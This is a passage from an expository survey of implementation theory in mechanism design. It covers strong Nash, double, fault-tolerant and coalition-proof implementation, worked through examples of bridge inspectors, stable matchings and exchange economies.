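Suh (1996) provided a procedure for this check in *An algorithm for checking strong Nash implementability*. One can carry out the test above by elimination, starting with every set as large as the second requirement allows and removing any outcome that violates either of the other two. Each removal can cause new violations, so one repeats this until none remain. If a set becomes empty, or a unanimous claim loses its own outcome, the rule is not implementable. *An algorithm for verifying double implementability in Nash and strong Nash equilibria* (2002) covers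 rules that must be implemented under both concepts, and *Computational implementation* (2022) provides Python code for finite problems under Nash equilibrium alone.

### Three conditions that are easy to check

Korpela (2013), in *A simple sufficient condition for strong implementation*, objected that existing characterisations either were hard to verify or applied only when reporters could hold a very wide range of preferences. He gave three conditions that together guarantee strong implementation with three or more reporters.

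- **Worst outcome.** There is an outcome $w$ that the rule never prescribes and that every reporter, in every state, ranks strictly below every other outcome.
- **Weak Pareto optimality.** The rule never prescribes an outcome if everyone strictly prefers some other one.
- **Axiom of sufficient reason.** If $a \in F(\theta)$ and $L_i(a,\theta) \subseteq L_i(b,\theta')$ for every reporter $i$, then $b \in F(\theta')$.

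Suppose the rule prescribes $a$ in state $\theta$. The axiom requires the rule to prescribe $b$ in state $\theta'$ if every reporter ranks $b$ in $\theta'$ at least as high as each outcome they ranked no higher than $a$ in $\theta$. Setting $b = a$ gives Maskin monotonicity. The axiom also implies *unanimity*, which requires the rule to accept any outcome that everyone ranks first. If everyone ranks $b$ first in $\theta'$, then for every reporter $i$, $L_i(b,\theta')$ contains all outcomes, including those in $L_i(c,\theta)$ for any outcome $c$ that the rule prescribes in any state $\theta$. The axiom then yields $b \in F(\theta')$.

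The bridge authority's rule passes this test once we add a fourth outcome, "dismiss", in which all three inspectors lose their jobs. Everyone ranks it last, and the authority never wants it. The rankings of the other three outcomes are unchanged. The table gives the lower contour sets at the outcome the authority wants.

| Inspector | No better than closing, if unsafe | No better than opening, if safe |
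|---|---|---|
| Ada | everything | everything |
| Ben | close, restrict, dismiss | everything |
| Cleo | close, dismiss | open, close, dismiss |

Both of Ada's sets contain every outcome, so the axiom applies only to outcomes that Ada ranks first. The authority always wants Ada's favourite, so the axiom and weak Pareto optimality both hold.

### How the flag mechanism works

*Strong implementation with partially honest individuals* (Savva 2018) reproduces the mechanism used in Korpela's proof. Each reporter announces an outcome, a state and a positive whole number, and can raise a flag to signal that they want to depart from what the others say. Four rules determine the result.

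1. If nobody raises a flag and all announce the same outcome $a$ and state $\theta$, with $a \in F(\theta)$, then $a$ takes effect.
2. If some reporters, the group $C$, raise flags and all the others announce the same $a$ and $\theta$, with $a \in F(\theta)$, look at the outcome named by the flag-raiser with the highest number. It takes effect if it lies in $\bigcup_{j \in C} L_j(a,\theta)$. Otherwise $a$ does.
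3. If everyone raises a flag, the reporter with the highest number gets the outcome he names.
4. In every other case, the worst outcome $w$ takes effect.

If several flag-raisers share the highest number, the one who comes first in a fixed order wins.

Under the second rule, the flag-raisers get what they ask for only if at least one of them ranks it no higher than $a$ in the state the others report. If the others tell the truth, that member does not gain, so the flag-raisers have no joint deviation from honest reporting that benefits all of them.

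Suppose the bridge is unsafe and all three inspectors announce "close, unsafe" without flags. Ben and Cleo, whose pact defeated the canonical mechanism, can raise flags and name opening, but the bridge stays closed because opening is in neither Ben's set nor Cleo's in the middle column of the table. They could get restriction, because Ben ranks it below closing, but Ben would refuse the deal for the same reason. Cleo cannot get restriction on her own, because she prefers it to closing.

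The pair also gain nothing if either of them disagrees with Ada without raising a flag, because the fourth rule then applies and all three inspectors lose their jobs. All three together could bring about any outcome, but Ada already has her favourite, so she has no reason to join in. Honest reports are therefore a strong equilibrium. In general, weak Pareto optimality ensures that no deviation by the whole group makes every member better off.

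But if all three announce "open, safe" when the bridge is unsafe, Ada can raise a flag and ask for closure. The authority grants her request because her set in the last column contains every outcome.

No strong equilibrium leads to a wrong outcome. Let the true state be $\theta'$ and the equilibrium outcome be $b$. Under the first two rules, any reporter $i$ can get any outcome in $L_i(a,\theta)$ by raising a flag, or keeping it up, and naming a number high enough to win. In equilibrium he does not gain by this, so $L_i(a,\theta) \subseteq L_i(b,\theta')$ for every $i$, and the axiom guarantees that $b$ is acceptable. Under the third rule, any reporter can get any outcome, so $b$ must be everyone's favourite, and unanimity makes it acceptable. Messages under the fourth rule are never a strong equilibrium, because everyone would gain by moving together to an outcome prescribed by the rule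 being implemented.

This mechanism also works with the change in Cleo's ranking that let her keep the safe bridge closed under the unanimity mechanism. In this one, all she can do is refuse to agree, which gets everyone dismissed, including her.

This result differs from Maskin's impossibility theorem because a veto can leave the reporter who uses it worse off. An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal exactly when every outcome lies in some reporter's lower contour set at that outcome. Enlarging those sets preserves this property, so the rule that accepts every weakly Pareto optimal outcome satisfies the axiom of sufficient reason. With three reporters and three outcomes, no mechanism can implement this rule in strong equilibrium if rankings are unrestricted. Korpela's mechanism implements it if there is also a fourth outcome, $w$, that everyone is certain to like least, even when rankings of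 the other three remain unrestricted. In Maskin's proof, a reporter who could block an outcome in the cyclic state could block it in every other state and still get something he preferred. With the fourth outcome available, blocking may instead bring about $w$, which he likes less than the outcome he is blocking.

### Stable matchings

Three senior inspectors must each work with one of three trainees. Everyone ranks the possible partners and considers working alone the worst outcome. A matching is *stable* if no senior and trainee both prefer each other to their current partners. The stable rule accepts every stable matching.

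This rule satisfies Korpela's conditions if the possible outcomes are the complete matchings plus one in which everybody works alone, which serves as $w$. A stable matching is weakly Pareto optimal, because if everyone preferred another matching, each pair in it would leave their partners for each other. To check the axiom, let $\mu$ be stable in $\theta$, and suppose that each person's lower contour set at $\mu$ in $\theta$ lies inside their lower contour set at $\nu$ in $\theta'$. If some senior and trainee preferred each other to their partners under $\nu$ in $\theta'$, any matching that joins them would lie outside both their lower contour sets at $\nu$, and therefore outside their sets at $\mu$ in $\theta$. They would then prefer each other to their partners under $\mu$ in $\theta$, which contradicts the stability of $\mu$, so $\nu$ is stable in $\theta'$.

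A mechanism for matching doesn't need flags or numbers. Everyone names a partner, and people who name each other are matched. If two people prefer each other to their current partners, they can name each other, so no unstable matching is a strong equilibrium outcome. Stable matchings are equilibrium outcomes because, when everyone names his partner in one, a person can gain only with a new partner who also deviates and gains, and stability rules out such pairs. *Games implementing the stable rule of marriage problems in strong Nash equilibria* (Suh 2003) proves more generally that any mechanism that lets each pair match regardless of what the others do implements the stable rule.

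### Reporters who prefer the truth when it costs them nothing

A designer may want a particular stable matching, such as the one the seniors like best, which the literature calls the man-optimal matching after the usual example of marriage. The rule that selects this matching fails monotonicity. Suppose the rankings are as follows.

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ada | Eve, Dan, Finn |
| Ben | Dan, Eve, Finn |
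| Cleo | Dan, Finn, Eve |
| Dan | Ada, Cleo, Ben |
| Eve | Ben, Ada, Cleo |
| Finn | Ada, Ben, Cleo |

The only stable matching is Ada with Dan, Ben with Eve and Cleo with Finn. Ada and Ben would both like to trade trainees, but Dan would then leave Ben for Cleo. Now suppose Dan ranks Ben above Cleo instead. The matching in which Ada and Ben trade trainees becomes stable, and it is the seniors' favourite stable matching. The original matching has not fallen in anyone's ranking, since Dan still likes Ada best. Monotonicity therefore requires the rule to keep accepting it, but the rule now picks the other one. So no mechanism implements the seniors' favourite stable matching in Nash or strong equilibrium if reporters care only about outcomes.

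Savva shows that a weak preference for honesty removes this obstacle. A reporter is *partially honest* if he prefers a true report to a false one whenever both would give him equally good outcomes. A report counts as true if it gives the actual state, whatever outcome it names. The reporter still lies if lying gets him an outcome he likes even slightly better.

If all reporters are partially honest and the designer knows it, three conditions suffice for strong implementation. First, some outcome must be strictly worse, for everyone and in every state, than every outcome the rule prescribes. Second, the rule must be weakly Pareto optimal. Third, the rule must satisfy *weak Pareto dominance*, which replaces the axiom of sufficient reason. It requires that if the rule prescribes $a$ in some state where everyone likes $b$ at least as much as $a$ and at least one person is indifferent between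 them, then the rule also prescribes $b$ in that state. Setting $\theta' = \theta$ in the axiom shows that it implies weak Pareto dominance. Unlike the axiom and monotonicity, weak Pareto dominance involves only one state at a time.

The mechanism stays the same. Suppose Dan has changed his ranking but all six people announce the old rankings and the old matching. Anyone can raise a flag, name the same matching and report the new rankings. This doesn't change the matching, and a partially honest person prefers the true report, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium. A reporter who has already raised a flag can also correct a false report by naming the current outcome with a high enough number. So in equilibrium everyone announces the true state.

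The argument about lower contour sets now shows only that everyone likes the outcome $b$ at least as much as the agreed outcome $a$. Since $a$ is weakly Pareto optimal, at least one person is indifferent between the two, and weak Pareto dominance makes $b$ acceptable. If everyone raises a flag, $b$ must be everyone's favourite. Weak Pareto optimality and weak Pareto dominance together imply unanimity, so $b$ is again acceptable.

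If no reporter is ever indifferent between two outcomes, weak Pareto dominance holds automatically. Given a suitably bad outcome and a mechanism that can produce every outcome, a rule is then implementable exactly when it is weakly Pareto optimal. Plurality voting and the Borda count are both weakly Pareto optimal, so they are implementable under these conditions even though they fail monotonicity.

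In matching, people are indifferent between matchings that give them the same partner, so Savva checks the condition directly. If a new matching harmed nobody, anyone who got a different partner would gain, and so would that partner. But then the two would have left their partners in the original matching, which contradicts its stability. The seniors' favourite is therefore implementable in strong equilibrium. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2013), in *Partially Honest Nash Implementation*, had characterised what partial honesty makes possible when reporters act alone, and Savva credits them with the corresponding result for matching under Nash equilibrium.

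His other application is the Nash bargaining solution, which divides a cake to maximise the product of the participants' utilities. Suppose three people share a cake of size 1 and each one's utility equals his share. Equal shares maximise the product. If the third person becomes more averse to risk, so that his utility is the square root of his share, the solution gives him 1/5 and the others 2/5 each. But a sure third of the cake has not fallen in his ranking, because he still refuses any lottery he would have refused in favour of it before. Monotonicity therefore requires equal shares to remain acceptable, so the solution violates it. Savva's conditions hold, with no cake for anyone as the bad outcome, so the solution is strongly implementable among partially honest people.

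### How much the assumptions carry

Both theorems depend on an outcome bad enough to deter everyone. Suppose the authority could not dismiss three inspectors at once and would open the bridge instead. When the bridge is unsafe and Ada and Cleo report honestly, Ben can announce "open, safe" without a flag. The fourth rule then applies, and Ben gets the open bridge he wanted.

The threat can also fail if the reporters can renegotiate the outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom warn that mechanisms which rely on very bad outcomes off the equilibrium path then no longer work. They say the general positive results for reporters acting alone seem to survive renegotiation in economic settings with three or more reporters. Those results offer little reassurance about collusion, because people who can coordinate their reports can probably also renegotiate an outcome that hurts them all.

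A credible threat can create a Nash equilibrium with the worst possible outcome. If the three inspectors announce three different things without raising flags, all of them lose their jobs, and none can prevent it by changing only his own message. The only reason this is not a strong equilibrium is that the three can escape by changing their messages together. The flag mechanism is therefore unsafe for reporters who cannot talk to each other, and even when they can, one careless message can get them dismissed.

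The numbers cause a more technical problem. When everyone has raised a flag and they disagree about the best outcome, whoever is losing can always name a higher number. No combination of messages is then an equilibrium, so the theory excludes these cases but doesn't predict what the reporters would do in them. Savva cites Matthew Jackson's 1992 criticism that unlimited message spaces make such mechanisms too permissive. Finite mechanisms can sometimes avoid the problem. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* constructs one that also works for rules with several acceptable outcomes and uses no payments in equilibrium, but its equilibrium concept covers only individual deviations.

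The assumption that everyone is partially honest is a strong one. Dutta and Sen showed in 2012 that in Nash implementation with three or more reporters, no veto power is sufficient by itself if at least one reporter is partially honest. The flag mechanism sometimes needs more than one. In the earlier plurality example with seven reporters, $b$ should win by four to three once two of them have moved it above $c$. Suppose we add a worst outcome $w$, and all seven announce the old rankings, under which $a$ wins.

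In this example, partial honesty helps only if the partially honest reporter is one of those who gain from the lie. If he is instead one of the two who changed their minds, he raises a flag, reports the truth and names $a$, since he cannot get anything better. The four supporters of $b$ still cannot get it, even by raising flags together, because all of them preferred $b$ to $a$ in the old rankings too, so the wrong outcome $a$ remains a strong equilibrium outcome. If one of the three supporters of $a$ is partially honest, $a$ is no longer a strong equilibrium outcome. His lower contour set at $a$ contains every outcome, so once he raises his flag to tell the truth, any supporter of $b$ can raise one too, name a higher number and get $b$.

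Savva supports the assumption with experiments by Hurkens and Kartik (2009), whose subjects were either always honest or tended to lie only when they gained by it. In *Behavioral strong implementation*, Hayashi, Jain and colleagues (2023) relax the standard model further, to reporters whose choices need not follow any fixed ranking, and find that group formation then greatly affects the design. Groups are also a problem for partial honesty, because it favours the truth only when a reporter is otherwise indifferent. A reporter who would rather not embarrass a colleague, or who expects even a small favour for going along, is no longer indifferent, so the false consensus can hold.

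## When only some coalitions can form or the designer does not know which

The results so far assume either that every reporter acts alone or that any group of reporters can coordinate. On most panels, only some groups can. Two inspectors may share an office while the third works in another city, and the road authority may not know who talks to whom.

### A known list of possible groups

Suh (1996), in *Implementation with coalition formation*, fully characterised the rules a designer can implement when he knows which groups can form. The list of these groups, $\mathcal{S}$, includes every reporter on his own. Messages are in equilibrium if no group in $\mathcal{S}$ can make all its members strictly better off by deviating. This is Nash equilibrium if $\mathcal{S}$ contains only single reporters, and strong equilibrium if it contains every group.

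Maskin monotonicity is necessary whichever coalitions can form, because the argument for it considers one deviating group at a time. Adapting the sets $X_C(p)$, which gave an equivalent of Dutta and Sen's condition, can provide an exact test. These sets contain the outcomes a group $C$ can reach when everyone else keeps to equilibrium messages. The adaptation changes two requirements.

- The designer must keep $C$ from gaining when it leaves an equilibrium only if $C$ is on the list.
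- The rule must accept an outcome in $X_C(p)$ whenever no group $D$ on the list has an outcome in $X_{C \cup D}(p)$ that all its members strictly prefer.

A longer list of coalitions can help or hurt the designer. It adds groups that could upset bad equilibria, but the designer also has to protect good equilibria against those groups. The extended bridge example, with Ada, Ben and Cleo, shows both effects. The table compares the canonical mechanism with the unanimity mechanism that has closing as its status quo.

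| Groups that can form, besides single inspectors | Canonical mechanism | Unanimity mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| none | works | fails |
| only Ben with Cleo | fails | fails |
| only all three together | works | works |
| every group | fails | works |

The canonical mechanism fails exactly when Ben and Cleo can make their pact. For the unanimity mechanism to work, it is necessary and sufficient that all three reporters can jointly abandon a mistaken consensus. An authority that knows which coalitions can form can pick the right mechanism, or perhaps change which ones can form by moving Ben to another office.

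### When the designer does not know the list

A designer who cannot tell which groups will form needs one mechanism that works for every possible list of groups. It is enough to check strong and Nash equilibria, because every strong equilibrium is an equilibrium for any list, and every equilibrium for any list is a Nash equilibrium. If the strong and the Nash equilibrium outcomes are both exactly the ones the rule prescribes, so are the equilibrium outcomes for every list in between. This is called *double implementation*. *Double implementation in Nash and strong Nash equilibria* (Suh 1997) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for it.

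The adapted test is demanding because the designer must keep every group from gaining by deviating from a good equilibrium, but can rely only on single reporters to deviate from a bad one.

Majority rule with three reporters, two outcomes and no ties meets both demands, and the canonical mechanism doubly implements it. If an honest consensus supports the majority's choice, at most one reporter prefers the other outcome, so no pair has a reason to deviate. If the consensus is false, a whistle-blower can break it under the single-dissenter rule. Maskin's simple vote does not doubly implement majority rule, because all three reporters may vote for an outcome that two of them dislike.

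In the bridge example, the authority could let Ada decide, because she always wants what the authority wants. This works for every list, but few designers have a reporter who always wants what they want.

### Why markets are easier

Maskin and David Schmeidler studied double implementation in exchange economies around 1980. Here the reporters are traders who own goods, and the designer wants a *competitive allocation*, in which everyone gets the best bundle he can afford at common prices. In Schmeidler's mechanism, each trader names prices and a trade $z_i$ that costs nothing overall at those prices. Traders who name the same prices form a group $S$ and exchange goods with each other. Each of them receives

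$$z_i - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} z_j,$$

so that the trades in the group balance. Someone who names prices that nobody else names keeps what he owns.

For example, one trader owns 5 loaves and 1 bottle, a second owns 1 loaf and 5 bottles, and a third owns 3 of each. Each wants to maximise the product of his loaves and bottles. At a price of one loaf per bottle, each trader's goods are worth 6 loaves, and the best bundle he can afford is 3 of each.

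Suppose at least two traders name the same prices. Any trader can name those prices and choose his request so that he receives any trade he can afford, so in equilibrium nobody does worse than his best affordable bundle. Nobody does better either, because a better bundle would cost more than what he owns is worth, leaving someone else with less than he could afford. Every such Nash equilibrium is therefore competitive. If all the traders name different prices, nobody trades. If there are also at least three traders, each with some of every good and smooth indifference curves, someone gains by naming the same prices as another trader.

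When a group deviates from the competitive equilibrium, members who keep naming the common prices still get bundles worth what they own, and members who name other prices can trade only among themselves. The group therefore ends up with goods worth exactly as much, at the common prices, as those it brought. If the first two traders deviate, they have goods worth 12 between them, but both are better off only if each gets a bundle worth more than 6. This argument doesn't depend on how the group divides its goods, so it also holds if members later trade outside the mechanism.

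Away from equilibrium, the formula can require a trader to hand over more than he has, so a practical version would need a further rule. Shin and Suh (1997), in *Double implementation by a simple game form in the commons problem*, sought simple mechanisms for sharing a resource. They identified a class of solutions that designers can doubly implement by asking users to announce quantities, without forcing anyone to take part.

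### A limit on the number of colluders

Even without a list, a designer may know that any conspiracy will be small. An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no group of at most $k$ reporters can gain by deviating together. Much of the work on this idea comes from computer science, where players often want to replace a trusted mediator with conversation among themselves. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, report that $n$ players can do this $k$-resiliently if $n > 2k$ and deviators can be suitably punished. If the conversation is asynchronous, meaning messages can arrive late, the known result needs $n > 3k$.

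Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, makes the harsher assumption that up to $k$ reporters may be *faulty* and do anything, whether by mistake, from malice, or because they care about something the designer has left out. Everyone knows $k$ but not which reporters are faulty. In a *fault-tolerant equilibrium*, each reporter's message is a best response no matter what up to $k$ of the others do, as long as the rest keep to their equilibrium messages. With $k = 0$ this is Nash equilibrium, and with $k = n-1$ each message must be a best response to anything the others send.

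Eliaz also requires the outcome to stay acceptable when up to $k$ reporters deviate from the equilibrium. This is a separate requirement. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, honest bidding is optimal whatever the others do, but one faulty bidder who bids too high can still win the good instead of the person who values it most.

His mechanism extends the canonical one. Everyone announces an outcome, a state and a whole number.

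1. If at least $n-k$ reporters announce the same $a$ and $\theta$, with $a \in F(\theta)$, then $a$ takes effect.
2. If exactly $n-k-1$ do, $a$ takes effect unless the other $k+1$ all agree on another announcement whose outcome $b$ none of them ranks above $a$ in state $\theta$. In that case they get $b$.
3. Otherwise, the reporter with the highest number gets the outcome he names.

This mechanism implements every rule that satisfies no veto power and *k-monotonicity*, as long as $n \geq 3$ and $k < n/2 - 1$. Under $k$-monotonicity, if the designer wants $a$ in $\theta$ but not in $\theta'$, there must be an outcome $b$ that at least $k+1$ reporters rank no higher than $a$ in $\theta$ and that at least one of them strictly prefers to $a$ in $\theta'$. This is stricter than Maskin monotonicity. For example, the rule that accepts any outcome somebody ranks first is monotonic but not 1-monotonic.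 If only one of three reporters prefers $a$ to $b$ and he then comes to prefer $b$, the rule drops $a$, but no second reporter had ranked $a$ above $b$. Doghmi and Ziad (2009) offer alternative conditions that, they say, all monotonic rules satisfy.

Eliaz's mechanism also limits deliberate collusion. A group of $k$ cannot disturb an honest consensus, and a group of $k+1$ can obtain only outcomes that none of its members prefers. Starting the contest over numbers takes $k+2$ reporters. To keep groups of up to $g$ colluders from gaining, the designer can set $k = g-1$, which requires $2g+1$ reporters. If up to $g$ reporters might do anything, the designer needs $2g+3$. The table gives the smallest panels, with the number of honest members in brackets.

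| Colluders or faulty reporters | Colluders who want to gain | Faulty reporters | Asynchronous conversation without a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (2) | 5 (4) | 4 (3) |
| 2 | 5 (3) | 7 (5) | 7 (5) |
| 5 | 11 (6) | 13 (8) | 16 (11) |
| 10 | 21 (11) | 23 (13) | 31 (21) |

Each further colluder calls for one more honest reporter under the first two standards and two more under the last.

### What this protection costs

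These numbers protect the honest equilibrium but do not rule out dishonest ones. Suppose Ben and Cleo each have a colleague with the same ranking, making five inspectors, and the authority sets $k = 1$. The bridge is unsafe, but all five announce "open, safe". Ada wants it closed, but four matching reports settle the outcome, so she cannot change it alone. None of the others prefers closing to opening. Ada and Cleo both prefer restricting the bridge to opening it, but the mechanism refuses that request because Cleo would also prefer restriction if the bridge were safe. The false consensus is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and no pair can gain by deviating from it.

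It is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium, because if a faulty colleague asked for closure, Ada would gain by joining in. Eliaz acknowledges that such unwanted Nash equilibria can remain, but argues that they are hard to sustain, since each reporter would have to know what the others expect of the faulty ones. This is not very reassuring when reporters can talk, because four of the five inspectors prefer an open bridge to a closed one and could agree on what to say.

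No mechanism removes the difficulty entirely. If no single reporter can change the outcome of an equilibrium, the same messages are a Nash equilibrium in every other state. A mechanism without wrong Nash equilibria must then produce the same outcome in every state. In *Safe Implementation*, Gavan and Penta find that if a rule picks one outcome per state and no deviation may change that outcome, the rule must be constant. They also dispute Eliaz's claim that every rule implementable under his concept is Nash implementable. The claim does hold for the rules in his main theorem, because those rules satisfy Maskin's two conditions.

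Gavan and Penta's own approach lets the designer name a larger set of outcomes $A(\theta)$ that he could accept in each state. Every Nash equilibrium must yield an outcome that the rule prescribes, and any $k$ deviations must lead to one in $A(\theta)$. They show that this is possible for $k < n/2$, again with at least three reporters, under conditions that strengthen monotonicity and no veto power. The restriction on threats can limit what the designer achieves. In one of their examples, a competition authority can break up collusion among three firms when demand is high only by threatening to let an indebted firm fail. But then a deviation when demand is low could also make the firm fail, which the authority could not accept, so it has to choose the same policy in both states.

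They suggest using the set $A(\theta)$ to guard against collusion by excluding every outcome that two reporters both prefer to the prescribed one. With $k = 2$, at least one member of any pair fails to gain, whatever the pair does, and there are no wrong Nash equilibria either. But this is stricter than resistance to pairs requires, because it rules out some outcomes even when the particular pair who could reach them would never agree to do so.

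### Rights to change the outcome

In Koray and Yildiz (2018), the designer assigns rights to move between positions instead of collecting messages. Each position has an outcome attached, and for every pair of positions the designer lists who may move from one to the other. A right can belong to one person or to a group that must act together. A position is stable if no person or group with a right to leave it wants to leave. The designer wants the stable positions in each state to yield exactly the outcomes the rule prescribes.

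In the *weak core*, a group wants to move only if every member strictly gains, while in the *strong core* it wants to move if at least one member gains and none loses. Whether rights for groups achieve more than rights for individuals depends on which core is used and on what a position can record.

| What a position records | Weak core | Strong core |
|---|---|---|
| an outcome and further information | groups add nothing | groups can add something if reporters may be indifferent |
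| only an outcome | groups can add something | groups can add something |

For the first case, let each position record an outcome $a$ and a state $\theta$ in which the rule prescribes it. Each reporter may replace $a$ with any outcome in $L_i(a,\theta)$. Nobody wants to replace $a$ if $\theta$ is the true state, but if the rule does not prescribe $a$ in the true state, monotonicity guarantees that some reporter does. Outcomes the rule never prescribes can have positions that anyone may leave for any other position. Implementation by group rights under the weak core also requires monotonicity, so group rights cannot implement any rule that individual rights cannot. Korpela, Lombardi and Vartiainen (2020), in *Do coalitions matter in designing institutions?*, credit this result to Koray and Yildiz for unrestricted rankings without ties. The general version requires monotonicity and a unanimity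 condition, both relative to a suitable set of outcomes.

No integer game is necessary here, because the designer can tailor the rights to each position. But the theory assumes that people look only one step ahead, as Korpela, Lombardi and Vartiainen (2019) point out in the working-paper version. Suppose an unsafe bridge is closed, and Ben has the right to restrict it instead, which he likes less than closure. If anyone can then move from restriction to any other outcome, Ben can open the bridge, which he likes best. Ada would close it again, and Ben could start over. Closure is still stable under the core, because Ben's first step makes him worse off, whatever he plans to do next.

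If a position records only an outcome, the rights to leave $a$ must be the same in every state where the rule prescribes $a$. Majority rule with three reporters and two outcomes then requires group rights. If any two reporters can together replace one outcome with the other, only the majority's choice is stable. With only individual rights, either some reporter can overturn a choice that the other two support, or no reporter can change the outcome and both outcomes are always stable.

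The general condition has the same logic. For each group $K$, let

$$\Lambda_K(a) = \bigcap_{\theta:\,a \in F(\theta)}\ \bigcup_{i \in K} L_i(a,\theta).$$

$K$ can safely have the right to move from $a$ to these outcomes, since in every state where the rule prescribes $a$, some member of $K$ would refuse. Under the weak core, assigning rights this way works exactly when two conditions hold. First, the rule accepts every outcome that all reporters rank first. Second, in every state where the rule rejects an outcome $a$ that it prescribes elsewhere, some group $K$ has an outcome in $\Lambda_K(a)$ that all its members strictly prefer to $a$. With individual rights, $K$ has to be a single person. Groups therefore achieve more than individuals exactly when a rule meets both conditions but, for some rejected outcome, no single person can serve as $K$.

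Under the strong core, giving rights to groups can matter even if positions record more than outcomes. Korpela, Lombardi and Savva (2024), in *The difference between the weak core and the strong core*, give an example with two people. The first always prefers $y$ to $x$. The second is indifferent between them in one state and prefers $x$ in the other. The designer wants to accept an outcome unless a change would help one person without hurting the other, so he rejects $x$ only when the second person is indifferent. A joint right to move from $x$ to $y$ achieves this, because the second person goes along when he is indifferent and refuses when he prefers $x$. Individual rights cannot achieve it, because the second person never gains by leaving $x$ and the first would leave it in both states.

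The rule in this example violates Maskin monotonicity, since $x$ does not fall in anyone's ranking when the second person becomes indifferent. The example therefore also refutes a remark in the 2020 paper that monotonicity remains necessary under the strong core. Korpela, Lombardi and Savva replace monotonicity with a weaker condition. For each group, including single reporters, it uses the set of outcomes that would leave all members indifferent or make at least one of them worse off. If none of these sets loses an outcome when the state changes, the rule must keep $a$. Together with unanimity, the condition is necessary and sufficient. Groups therefore achieve more for exactly the rules that pass this test but fail the one based on Maskin monotonicity. If reporters are never indifferent between different outcomes, the two cores coincide and the advantage disappears.

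A designer may not know whether people will join a group when they gain nothing from it themselves. If positions can record more than outcomes, individual rights solve this problem for every rule that is implementable in the weak core, because a person acting alone moves only when he gains, whichever assumption about groups is correct. When positions record only outcomes, a design that works under both assumptions can be harder to find.

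Indifference is common in matching, for example when a school gives many applicants the same priority. In these settings, Korpela, Lombardi and Savva show that rights can implement the rule that selects every stable matching that cannot be changed to help someone without hurting someone else. This works under the strong core but not under the weak core, so it depends on people being willing to join exchanges that benefit only others.

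## Implementation when only self-enforcing deviations count

A strong equilibrium must withstand every pact that would benefit all its members, even one they would not keep. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, consider this too demanding. A designer who requires strong equilibrium may reject a mechanism because of a pact that its members would break.

### A pact that neither member would keep

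Two inspectors can each back or dispute a contractor's false claim that a bridge is safe. Their payoffs are as follows, with the first inspector's listed first.

| | Second backs | Second disputes |
|---|---|---|
| First backs | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First disputes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, where backing the claim is cooperation and disputing it is defection. Each inspector earns more by disputing the claim, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to dispute it. This is not a strong equilibrium, because both would gain by backing the claim together. Since every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, the game has no strong equilibrium.

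The joint lie poses little danger because it is not self-enforcing. If the inspectors agree to back the claim and then write their reports separately, each can raise his payoff from 3 to 4 by disputing it instead. Mutual disputing is therefore coalition-proof.

### The definition, built up from one player

Bernheim and colleagues define coalition-proof equilibrium by recursion on the number of players. The recursion uses the smaller games that the members of a group $S$ play among themselves when the messages of everyone outside $S$ are fixed.

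1. In a game with one player, a message is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no other message gives him more.
2. In a game with $n$ players, a combination of messages $m$ is *self-enforcing* if, for every group $S$ smaller than the whole, $m_S$ is a coalition-proof equilibrium of the game that $S$ plays while the others keep to $m$.
3. A self-enforcing combination is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no other self-enforcing combination is strictly better for all $n$ players.

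*Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium* (Keiding and Peleg, 2002) uses an equivalent definition of coalition-proof equilibrium that is often easier to apply. A deviation by one player counts if he gains. A deviation by a larger group counts if every member gains and no smaller group within it has a further deviation that counts. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group has a deviation that counts.

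With two players, a coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for which no other Nash equilibrium makes both players better off. With any number of players, every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation* (Safronov, 2018) uses the term differently, for mechanisms in which no group gains by misreporting together, whether or not its members would keep to the plan.

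The inspectors' majority vote with fines also fails under the weaker standard. When two of the three agree to call an unsafe bridge safe, each gets 1. Either would get 0 by reporting truthfully instead, so their agreement is self-enforcing and honest reporting is not coalition-proof.

When only self-enforcing deviations count, the canonical mechanism works in the extended bridge example. Any pact between Ben and Cleo to open the unsafe bridge is not self-enforcing, because Cleo can win the integer game alone and have the bridge restricted instead. Ada already has her favourite outcome and joins no pact, so honest reporting is coalition-proof.

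The same reasoning applies to any rule that is weakly Pareto optimal. When two or more reporters, but not all, disrupt an honest consensus in a way that benefits each of them, any one of them can also win the integer game alone. Their agreement therefore lasts only if they all rank its outcome first. Honest consensus is coalition-proof as long as no two reporters share a favourite that they both prefer to the prescribed outcome.

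### Games with no coalition-proof equilibrium

Moreno and Wooders give a three-player game in which no Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two.

In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. Neither player 1 nor player 2 can produce a match alone, but if both switch to tails, they win. This gives them their highest possible payoff, so neither wants to leave the pact. The equilibrium with heads and tails exchanged fails in the same way. In the third and last Nash equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin, all three match a quarter of the time, and players 1 and 2 expect to lose half a penny each. If they both choose heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and break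 even, and again neither can do better by leaving the pact.

In *Coalitional Rationalizability*, Ambrus (2006) gives an example in which the players have an obvious common interest. Three players vote secretly on how to divide a dollar, and a division with at least two votes takes effect. If every proposal gives each player at least 25 cents, each player also receives 100 dollars. No coalition-proof equilibrium exists. From equal thirds, for instance, two players can switch to a division that gives them 37.5 cents each and leaves the third with 25. Ambrus proposes an alternative in which groups agree only to avoid certain strategies. Under this alternative, the predicted outcome is that everyone offers everyone else at least 25 cents, but the rest of the division remains open.

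He also objects that coalition-proofness restricts who can make agreements with whom in debatable ways. Someone who leaves a pact can make new plans only with its other members. Cleo can betray Ben on her own, but she cannot arrange the betrayal with Ada, who was never in the pact. A pact can therefore count as stable even though a member could break it with an outsider's help, or as unstable because of a betrayal that an outsider would in turn undo.

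### Where the proof of monotonicity breaks down

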